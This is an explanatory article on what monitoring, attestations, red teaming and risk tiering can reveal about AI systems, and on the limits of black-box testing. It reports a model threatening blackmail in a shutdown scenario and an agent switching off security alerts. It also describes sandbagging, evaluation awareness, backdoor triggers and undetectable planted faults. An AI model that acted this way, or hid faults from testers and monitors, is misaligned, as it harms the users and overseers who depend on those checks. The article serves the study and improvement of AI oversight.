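# What output monitoring, vendor attestations, red teaming and risk tiering can and cannot reveal about an AI system

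## The four external controls and the risks they are meant to catch

Organisations that buy, regulate or test an AI system mostly judge it from the outside. A hospital that licenses a chat assistant can read the assistant's answers, the supplier's documents and the relevant law. It can rarely inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, or its activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Regulators and independent testers are usually in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

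An external control is a check that uses only a system's inputs, its outputs, or statements and classifications about it. The four in wide use are output monitoring, vendor attestation, red teaming and risk tiering. A buyer may well find all four in one procurement file, so it is easy to overlook how different their data are.

### What each control works from

Output monitoring is automatic or human review of what a deployed system writes and does. It covers real traffic, which includes users' requests, the system's answers and, if the system can act, a record of the tools it called. A filter or a second model scores each item, or a person reads a sample. The detection rate is the share of real faults that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that it flags.

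Monitoring is meant to catch problems that tests before release miss. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that the same input can produce different outputs and that controlled tests do not reproduce the variety of real use. They define monitoring to include service reliability, legal compliance and effects on people, as well as review of outputs. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they describe the field's methods and vocabulary as immature.

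A vendor attestation is a statement by the supplier, or by an auditor it hired, that the system or the supplier's practices meet a description or standard. It may be a system card, which is a developer's own report on a model's tests, safeguards and known limits, or a certificate from an outside firm. Some attestations are much less substantial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom it does not hire. A regulator's finding is therefore not an attestation,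 even when it is favourable.

Attestations are meant to catch missing or careless practice. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, an auditor can expose a glaring gap between a company's policies and its documentation, but takes the company's statements largely at face value and so misses deliberate concealment. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a complaint by the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, that certifications generally establish only that development followed a promised set of guidelines, typically ones written by the developer or its industry. The union has an interest in the matter, but its logic is hard to fault, since a certificate can't cover more than the standard it is based on.

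Red teaming is a deliberate search by testers for inputs that make a system fail or cause harm. The testers write the inputs, or have a program generate them, and record the outputs. Most of this happens before release, though a team can also attack a live product. Definitions vary. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, and notes that testers often work in a controlled setting and together with the developer. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises a narrower usage that covers only attacks by prompt. Such attacks resemble stress testing more than the cybersecurity exercise that gave the practice its name, and the narrow usage leaves out AI systems that are not language models. A failure found by a red team is strong evidence because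 anyone can try the input again, but the value of finding no failures depends on who looked, for how long and with what methods.

Risk tiering assigns a system to a class based on its use, training compute (the amount of calculation that went into training) or measured capability, and the class determines which duties apply. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they enter the market. NTIA recommended mandatory audits for systems designated high-risk, but conceded that the designation is difficult to make outside a specific context of use. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) offers a reason by separating severity from risk. In its account, a severe fault in a model becomes an operational risk only where it meets real users, institutional processes and sensitive information.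 The same model could therefore belong in a low tier at one firm and a high tier at another.

Company schemes tend to sort by capability instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since rewritten, under which the company would routinely test its models to confirm that their capabilities were far enough below set thresholds for a given safety standard to remain appropriate. Any weakness in such tests carries over to the tiers based on them. A tier based on use or compute is a decision about how closely to examine a system, made without observing its behaviour.

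| Control | Data it receives | Who produces the data | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitoring | Real requests, answers and tool calls | Users and the deployed system | After release |
| Vendor attestation | Documents, internal test results, staff statements | The supplier, sometimes with a hired auditor | Before release, with later renewals |
| Red teaming | Test inputs and the resulting outputs | Testers, in-house or outside | Mostly before release |
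| Risk tiering | Intended use, training compute, capability scores | Mostly the supplier, under a rule from a legislature or the company itself | Before release, and again after major changes |

### Inputs tried, inputs not tried, and the inside of the model

People who read the results of these controls may want to know how the system behaves on inputs already tried, how it will behave on untried inputs, or what the model is like inside. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

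A test log shows how a system behaved on the inputs tried, though its outputs may vary if the same inputs are run again. Predicting its behavior on new inputs requires an assumption, normally that they resemble the old ones. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators use rules of thumb to choose relevant ones. They add that no finite number of queries can support a guarantee without further assumptions, a claim backed by formal proofs. Cen and Alur treat the inference from tested to new inputs as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with a rule, decides in advance how often a false accusation would be tolerable, and works out how much evidence would overturn the presumption. The result still depends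 on where the test inputs came from.

The failure rate measured in red teaming can be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Red teamers pick hard inputs on purpose, so they may well record more failures than customers ever meet, but they can also leave out something that customers do all day. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on lawyers' use of AI tools, argues that the actual failure rate must be at least as high as the measured one, because testers who see only outputs can confirm only the failures visible there. This seems right for a fixed set of inputs, but it does not carry over to ordinary use, where the inputs are different.

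An example from Casper and colleagues shows what access to a model's internals can add to external testing. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If they match, the model did not pander on those questions. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the probe cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on other questions either. This evidence is not conclusive, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there. A probe that succeeds also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe found.

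### Internal risks

An internal risk is a property of the model, such as a hidden objective or a concealed capability, that may not show in its observed behaviour. The cases below are invented but ordinary.

Suppose a purchasing assistant has a hidden objective. Its training data happened to reward recommending one supplier, and the model learned to favour that supplier, but only when two offers are close. Each recommendation looks defensible by itself, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find nothing to flag.

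A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but leave out a security check whenever a file mentions a certain client. The trigger may be a backdoor that someone planted or an accident of training. Testers who never include the client's name will not find the flaw. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box methods were unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss.

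Testers can easily miss a concealed capability. If a model declines every request for help with breaking into a computer network, a tester might record that it cannot help, even though it may still have the knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove resurfaced after further training on a small number of new examples. A model may also perform below its true ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

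The last case is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. For example, a customer-service assistant might be patient with a furious customer because the order number is 12345 and the story is a little too neat, but be curt with real customers. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. This makes good results harder to interpret, because a low deception rate could reflect an honest model or one that noticed the test. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, another outside tester, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

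External controls can detect such properties only through their effects or through disclosure. A red team may find a trigger, monitoring may detect the damage after the trigger has fired, and a candid supplier may disclose the training data that introduced it. The risk tier determines how much testing, monitoring and disclosure is required.

### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about an AI system beyond its effects and the vendor's disclosures depends on their access to it. Casper and colleagues set out the levels of access that most later work starts from.

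With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. The tester can run test sets, try attacks by hand, or use a program that varies the wording of attacks and keeps the versions that work.

Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. A tester can use these probabilities to distinguish a refusal that was almost certain from one where the model nearly complied. A tester who saw only outputs would need many repeated runs to find the difference.

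White-box access means full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, with the freedom to train the model further. A gradient records how much a chosen output would change if each input value or weight shifted slightly. An attacker can start from an ordinary prompt, use the gradient to find changes that make a forbidden answer more likely, apply them and repeat. Many black-box attacks estimate the gradient from a large number of queries, which is much less efficient. The method is harder to apply to text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers have found several ways around this. A tester with white-box access can also alter the activations directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant ability returns. None of this requires the developer to hand over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement in which auditors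 run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the model.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also include technical help from the developer's staff, and Brundage and colleagues add interviews, board minutes and attendance at meetings. This access helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if they know that the people who rated a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to test for first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without direct access to a developer's systems and practices, outsiders struggle to judge how it uses its own models in-house, for example to write code or monitor other models.

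Papers define "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify permission to fine-tune a model on custom data as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a firm that runs another company's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool records but not the weights. Readers therefore learn little from an audit's "grey-box" label unless the audit also lists what the auditors could see.

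In practice, outside evaluators have been able to do little more than query AI systems. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic training documentation, and saw models' written reasoning only in limited pilots. Charnock and colleagues also note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access can ever be enough. Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues call it insufficient for a rigorous one.

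### An assistant with a hidden fault

Suppose a firm buys an assistant that handles a million requests a month. The supplier has provided a system card and a certificate, a red team has attacked the assistant, somebody has assigned it a risk tier, and the firm monitors its outputs. The firm has black-box access to the model and its own logs.

The assistant has a hidden fault that appears on 1 in 100,000 test inputs but on 1 in 100 real requests (the numbers are invented). One kind of input triggers it, perhaps a question with a long e-mail thread pasted underneath. Employees send such questions all day, but the people who wrote the tests seldom thought to include them. Rao and colleagues give this kind of mismatch between tests and real use as a reason to keep measuring after release. It can arise even when the supplier is honest and the model is not scheming.

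## What theory proves about judging a system by its behaviour

The supplier could have two versions of the firm's assistant, one with the hidden fault and one that is identical except that it copes with long e-mail threads. A tester who never pastes in a long thread will get the same answers from both, so the tester can't tell from the test log which version the firm bought.

### Two assistants with the same test log

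Statisticians call a property identifiable if enough data would distinguish any two systems that differ in it. For example, a coin's bias is identifiable from tosses, but no number of tosses without money at stake would show whether the person tossing it would cheat for money.

The argument that behavioural tests cannot identify a hidden fault depends on three assumptions. The first is that the tests cover only some of the inputs the model could receive. The second is that the model can behave differently depending on something that differs between tests and use, such as prompt length or a sentence announcing an evaluation. The third is that the models the supplier might have built include at least two that respond identically to every test but differently to some other inputs.

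The probability of any test log depends on what the tester sends and how the model responds. The tester follows the same procedure with both models, and both respond alike, so each possible log is as likely with one model as with the other. Any rule for turning logs into verdicts will therefore pass the two models equally often.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such models exist, and a critic could say that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption is easy to defend for large language models, because they can represent a great many rules, including rules with exceptions, and a finite test set cannot exclude an exception that it does not cover. It fails for a very simple system. If an evaluator knows that a system's output is a straight-line function of one number, testing two different inputs is enough to determine its output for every input.

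None of this means that a model that passes is deceptive, or even probably faulty. The firm may have good reasons beyond the test log to think it has the sound version, such as the supplier having trained the assistant on thousands of e-mail threads. Testing is also useful, since each pass rules out every model that would have failed, but repeating the same kind of test cannot distinguish between models that respond identically to it.

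*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a peer-reviewed ICML paper by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), proves that even a tester who could try every possible input could not certify, from the outputs alone, that a model will stay aligned after an update. The paper calls a model aligned if it gives none of the answers on a specified list of forbidden ones. The result holds because models with different weights can give exactly the same answers, but further training acts on the weights, so the same update can affect those models differently. The team also deliberately built language models that passed standard black-box tests but misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data. This experiment shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are. A firm that fine-tunes its assistant on its own correspondence would still be unwise to rely on tests from before the change.

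### How wrong an estimate must be

In the cases so far, the tests missed the trigger completely. The firm's tests contain it, but very rarely. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses four quantities to derive how much a tester can learn in that situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the firm's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Share of test inputs that contain the trigger | 0.00001 |
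| δ | Share of real requests that contain the trigger | 0.01 |
| L | Loss gap: how much worse the average result is with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| m | Number of tests | 10,000 |

If L is 1, the faulty version gets every request with the trigger completely wrong and every other request right. The risk in use, which is the average loss per real request, is 0 for the sound version and δL, or 0.01, for the faulty one. At a million requests a month, the faulty version gives 10,000 bad answers a month.

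The tester draws m test inputs at random and uses the system's answers to estimate its risk in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two versions, the average error of this estimate is at least (δL/4)(1−ε)^m. The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard technique that compares two possible worlds.

1. One random test misses the trigger with probability 1−ε, so m independent tests all miss it with probability (1−ε)^m. When they do, both versions produce the same log.
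2. The true risks of the two versions differ by δL. Any estimate falls on one side of the midpoint between them. If the truth is on the other side, the estimate is off by at least δL/2.
3. Suppose that the firm is equally likely to have either version. When the log is the same for both, the tester can do no better than toss a coin to pick the side. The chance of picking the wrong one is therefore at least half of (1−ε)^m.
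4. Multiplying δL/2 by half of (1−ε)^m gives the bound. This is an average over the two versions, and the error for the worse of them cannot be below the average.

For the firm's assistant, the probability that 10,000 tests never include the trigger is (1−0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.905. The tester's average error is therefore at least about 0.0023, which is nearly a quarter of the range between the two possible values of the true risk, 0 and 0.01.

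The bound also understates the tester's error. The best strategy here is to report a risk of about 0.0048 if no test fails and 0.01 if one does, which gives an average error of about 0.0048 whichever version the firm has. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can do little better than report a risk about halfway between those of the two versions.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This holds for inputs from the same source as the tests, but the faulty version fails on 100 in 10,000 real requests.

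### How many tests a rare fault takes

If a share ε of inputs contains the trigger, a tester who samples at random needs 1/ε tests on average to find the first one. Srivastava shows that ln(1/η)/ε tests, where ln is the natural logarithm, are enough to keep the chance of missing the trigger altogether below η. For rare triggers, almost that many are also necessary. The table applies the formula to three rates.

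| Share of inputs with the trigger | Inputs for a 95% chance of at least one | Inputs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the firm's real requests) | About 300 | About 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the firm's test inputs) | About 300,000 | About 460,000 |

A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen real requests is therefore as likely to encounter the fault as a tester who runs 300,000 tests. This is a strong theoretical argument for output monitoring, though users will already have received bad answers to about three of those requests.

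A reviewer may also see a faulty answer and not recognise it. Srivastava's main results assume that faulty answers can always be told apart from sound ones. If a reviewer would recognise only half of the faulty answers, the numbers in the table double. The purchasing assistant's bias towards one supplier is much harder to detect, because the reviewer would need to compare many recommendations.

The same arithmetic covers a model that recognises tests. If it behaves well on any input it classifies as a test and badly on everything else, the trigger is the absence of signs of testing, and ε is the chance that it mistakes a test for real use. If it never makes that mistake, ε is 0 and the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in m tests, (1−ε)^m, stays at 1 however many tests are run. If it mistakes 1 test in 1,000, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of at least one slip. More testing is therefore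 futile only if recognition is perfect. That is a very demanding assumption, although Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes models as increasingly able to tell tests from deployment and adapt their behaviour. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* concludes that black-box alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

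### Testers who choose their inputs

Red teamers choose each new input based on what earlier answers led them to suspect, rather than sampling at random. Srivastava gives a separate bound for testers who adapt in this way. Their worst-case average error is at least (εL/4)(1−mε). For the firm's numbers, this is about 0.000002, roughly a thousandth of the bound for random tests.

The bound is so much weaker because the proof makes the fault as rare in use as it is in tests. Srivastava uses a hash function, a rule that gives every input a number without any visible pattern, and inputs whose number falls below ε set off the fault. Any input a tester picks has the same small chance ε of being one of them, so choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help. But users' requests also set off the fault at an average rate of ε, so a million requests a month would produce about ten bad answers instead of 10,000.

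Srivastava acknowledges this limit in the full text but still claims a bound of δL/16 for adaptive testers in the abstract on the paper's listing page. For the firm, that bound would be about 0.0006, almost 280 times what the full text proves. The listing shows a single version, submitted on 19 February 2026, and no journal or conference. The argument for random tests holds up, but it is best to treat the paper as an unreviewed draft and check each result separately.

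The large gap returns against adaptive testers only if the trigger is rare for anyone testing and common for users. Srivastava achieves this with a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that anyone who has it can run forward but nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key. Whoever controls the deployment holds the key and can put the trigger into every real request. Testers without the key have practically no chance of producing the trigger in any feasible number of queries. A long secret password would serve the same purpose against testers who see only inputs and outputs.

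The proof assumes that such functions exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that testers cannot run the function forward. Srivastava points out that testers who could do so would be able to produce triggers at will. A tester with the weights might therefore defeat this particular fault by finding the calculation inside the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues, whom Srivastava cites, proved in 2022 that under cryptographic assumptions some planted faults are undetectable even from the weights.

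These results are about sabotage. The fault in the firm's assistant is accidental and needs no secret key to trigger it, and a tester who thinks of pasting in a long e-mail thread will find it at the first attempt. A skilled red team could therefore still be much better than random testing at finding accidental faults, though it can't promise that it has found them all.

### What a probe would add

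Srivastava also asks what a tester could do with a probe that uses the model's internal state to detect whether the trigger is present. The relevant measure of the probe is γ, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that does no better than chance has γ = 0. A probe that flags 95% of the requests with the trigger and 5% of the others has γ = 0.9.

Let ε_R be the error in the risk estimate that the tester will tolerate, and η the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Srivastava's theorem is that the following number of samples is enough:

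m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) log(12/η)

The rarity of the trigger in tests, ε, no longer appears. The tester instead needs a probe of known quality, m samples from real use and m from tests. The probe's quality is hard to know, because measuring a detection rate normally takes examples of the fault, which the tester has not yet found.

The number of samples is also large. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.005 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 4.9 million, or nearly five months of the firm's traffic. That many samples is sufficient but not the minimum, so a better method might need far fewer.

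The proof also contains an algebraic error. To estimate the risk on requests with the trigger, Srivastava averages the losses on the requests that the probe flags and then corrects for false alarms, but the correction ignores how rare the trigger is. In the firm's traffic, a probe with γ = 0.9 of the kind just described would raise about five false alarms for every real hit, so most of the flagged requests are harmless. If the losses come from real requests, the formula settles on a risk of −0.0066 when the true value is 0.01, however many samples the tester collects. A failure rate cannot be negative, and the error is more than three times the tolerance. The separate formula for the trigger's frequency works, so the approach may be repairable, but the paper does not establish the bound as written. The printed proof also includes a calculation that Srivastava abandons partway through.

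If the firm can score the answers to real requests, it can estimate the risk more simply, with the same tolerance and confidence, by averaging the scores of about 74,000 randomly chosen requests, a little over two days of traffic. This method requires no access to the model's internals. The sample size follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages that Srivastava also uses.

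A probe is therefore hardly worth using if the firm only wants to know its overall failure rate and can recognise a failure on sight. It could be more useful for flagging a request before the answer goes out, or when reviewers cannot tell a bad answer from a good one. Both uses depend on how well real probes perform, which has to be tested by experiment.

### When tests can support a general claim

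Theory also gives conditions under which testing works. Srivastava notes that if a stand-in for real traffic differs from it by τ, the resulting error in the risk is at most τL. Here τ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of inputs. The firm's tests and real requests differ only in their share of long e-mail threads, so τ may be only about 0.01. That is enough to hide the whole fault, because all the failures are in the 1% of real use that the test set doesn't match.

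*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), another peer-reviewed ICML paper, considers a tester who wants to know a model's average failure rate in each setting where people use it, such as the departments of a firm. If the settings have nothing in common, the tester can do no better than test each separately, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of settings.

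If the settings overlap, one shared test set may be enough. The number of tests then grows with (1+V) log(k/η)/t², where k is the number of settings, t the tolerance and η the acceptable chance of error. V measures how poorly the best single source of test inputs covers its worst-covered setting. For example, an equal mix of inputs from two departments contains every kind of request at least half as often as either department does, so V is at most 1.

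To estimate the risk for one department, the tester weights each result by how many times more common that input is in the department than in the tests. This works well if no weight is very large. In the firm's original test set, a request with the trigger would need a weight of about 1,000. The estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions of the tests, but the firm runs them only once. With 10,000 tests, its estimate would be 0 about nine times in ten, and most of the other times it would be 0.1, which is ten times the true risk.

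Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator fully knows what the settings look like. The firm's testers did not know that long threads were common or that they mattered. A sample of real requests would have shown them that long threads were common, even if no one knew that they mattered. This is a good reason for a buyer to supply such a sample before the tests begin.

Claims that a model always follows a rule are much harder to support than claims about averages. Suppose a supplier says its program adds any two 32-bit numbers correctly. There are about 18 billion billion pairs. If the program gets a million of them wrong, in no pattern, a tester would need on the order of ten trillion tests to find an error. Wu and colleagues prove a general result for Boolean circuits, which are programs built from simple logic gates. No test procedure can reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from a flawed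 one unless the number of queries approaches the number of possible inputs divided by the number of errors. This is true even if the tester makes more queries than there are bits in the circuit's description.

Black-box tests alone cannot certify a supplier's statement that its assistant "never" reveals confidential data. They could support a statement that the assistant reveals such data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of a specified kind. A buyer should probably prefer the second statement, although it sounds worse.

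### Where the assumptions fail

Several assumptions make the proofs more pessimistic than practice. Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. The main bounds also assume that a faulty model gives no sign of its fault on any other input. Accidental faults are rarely so isolated. An assistant that fails on long threads may well be slightly unreliable on moderately long ones, and a tester who notices this knows where to look next. The proof for adaptive testers excludes such clues because its triggers are scattered.

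The proofs also assume that the tester does not know how people use the system. A firm that has run an assistant for a month has logs of a million real uses. Privacy rules or contracts may keep those logs from an outside evaluator, but these are legal and organisational obstacles that the parties can negotiate.

The counts in the table also rest on an optimistic assumption, that each input is an independent random draw. Most test sets are fixed collections, and many of their items are variations on a few templates, so 300,000 tests may contain far fewer than 300,000 chances to meet a trigger. Real requests also come in clusters. If the trigger is a long thread and only the sales department pastes those in, a reviewer could read 300 requests from the accounts department and find nothing wrong.

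## What tests on frontier models show about red teaming

The proofs don't show how well a skilled red team does against an ordinary model. Published reports from AI companies and outside testers on tests of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, give a partial answer.

### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026, went through the usual stages, starting with deciding the scope. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI bases its cybersecurity and biology safeguards on threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker could get from a request to serious damage. The company reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so it placed barriers along the whole chain. On this view, a single bad answer matters less than a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for many different forbidden requests.

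Testers also need access. METR (2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, reports that OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR was measuring ability rather than attacking safeguards, but a red team could use the same materials. A version without the usual refusals helps a tester find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. OpenAI separately built custom configurations of its system to help the UK's AI Security Institute test it.

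The attacks on GPT-5.6 came from expert staff, external testers and automated search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, for about 80 years. OpenAI calls this its most intensive safeguard testing for any release so far, and planned to continue it after launch. But GPU hours measure effort, and an automated search could use them all on variations of a few ideas.

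OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a model to attack its other models because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and the latest models already scored so well on common robustness tests that the tests were of little further use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the automated attacker is weak at attacks spread over several exchanges and has limited reach with attacks hidden in images, and that OpenAI leaves these to human testers. If GPT-Red finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model can resist attacks in long conversations.

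Somebody must then decide which outputs count as failures. There are usually too many for people to read, so companies use other language models as judges. Business Standard, reporting on an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, lists several weaknesses of these judges. They can overlook harmful information, or favour longer answers or models from their own developer. They may also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Such errors lower the detection rate of the whole exercise, however good the attacks were.

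The last stages are repair and reporting. The UK institute's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers, the models that screen inputs and outputs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

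### What a failure proves

A jailbreak that testers can repeat proves that the safeguards have a hole, but not that the hole matters much in practice. Anthropic, writing about its own audits on its Alignment Science Blog, says this depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. It adds that failure rates may differ between models partly because the auditors did not find the version of the scenario most likely to make one of them fail.

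In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the e-mails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one after another. The experiment showed that the model could behave this way, but did not measure how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

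In July 2025, the UK institute criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Without a control, a reader cannot tell whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own or following what it took to be instructions. The institute acknowledged that some studies had good controls, and several researchers replied that extreme scenarios help find dangers early. Both sides seem right, because a demonstration is enough to justify looking for a fault, but estimating how often the fault occurs requires a different experiment.

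### What a clean result leaves open

A clean red-team result covers only what the testers thought to try. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent, a model that acts through software tools, not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from the company's monitoring system and switched off security alerts. A red team could have tested whether the agent would disable alerts when asked to and still have missed this.

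More red teaming reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. SC Media reported that GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red teaming before its release in August 2025, yet at least three outside groups soon claimed to have jailbroken it.

Results also go out of date. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, by rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and adding new automated attacks, and concluded that Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A buyer who had relied on the September result would have been wrong about the November models. Rerunning old attacks is still worthwhile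 because it catches holes that reopen, but it can't find new ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester can sometimes estimate the risk of failures that never appear in the test. One method is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. A tester with grey-box access can use the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely an input is to produce a particular bad answer, even if the chance is one in a million.

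Suppose the tester does this for 10,000 inputs (the numbers are invented). The chance of the bad answer is above 1 in 1,000,000 for 100 of the inputs, above 1 in 100,000 for ten of them and above 1 in 10,000 for only one. Each time the chance rises tenfold, the number of inputs above it falls tenfold. The test will almost certainly produce no bad answer, but if the pattern continues, a month's traffic of a million requests should include about one with a chance of 1 in 100 or more.

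This forecast is fragile. Counts of ten and one are too small to show whether the true drop is tenfold or fifteenfold, and if it is fifteenfold, the worst request in a million has only about a 1 in 400 chance of producing the bad answer. The method also requires test inputs that resemble real use and a bad answer specified in advance. It would fail completely for the assistant that can't handle long e-mail threads, because that fault appears all at once and inputs without a long thread give no sign of it.

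### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make even a perfect set of test inputs misleading. The most direct way to measure it from outside is to ask the model. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models and two human reviewers to tell them apart.

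Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In ordinary chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for humans. When the transcripts showed a model carrying out tasks with tools, Gemini scored 0.95 and humans 0.996. Models recognized tests from formatting and synthetic web pages, and some named the benchmark (the standard test) that a transcript came from. All the models said "test" too often. Asking can itself prompt suspicion, so a model that answers correctly might not have suspected a test if it hadn't been asked.

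Researchers can avoid that problem by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for six models at OpenAI, in tests and in comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases (the detection rate) and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones (the false-alarm rate). By this measure, the models are good but far from perfect at recognising tests, and some also took a substantial minority of real jobs for tests.

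Chinese models also show evaluation awareness. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero within a few months.

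Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any recognition that it does not write down, which researchers can look for only in its activations. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its instruments for measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic adds that the models may also understand how it monitors them better than it thinks, which would weaken monitoring as well as testing.

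OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) takes a similar position. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of its models better at detecting tests, so a setting realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can fail if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Consistent with this trend, the GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

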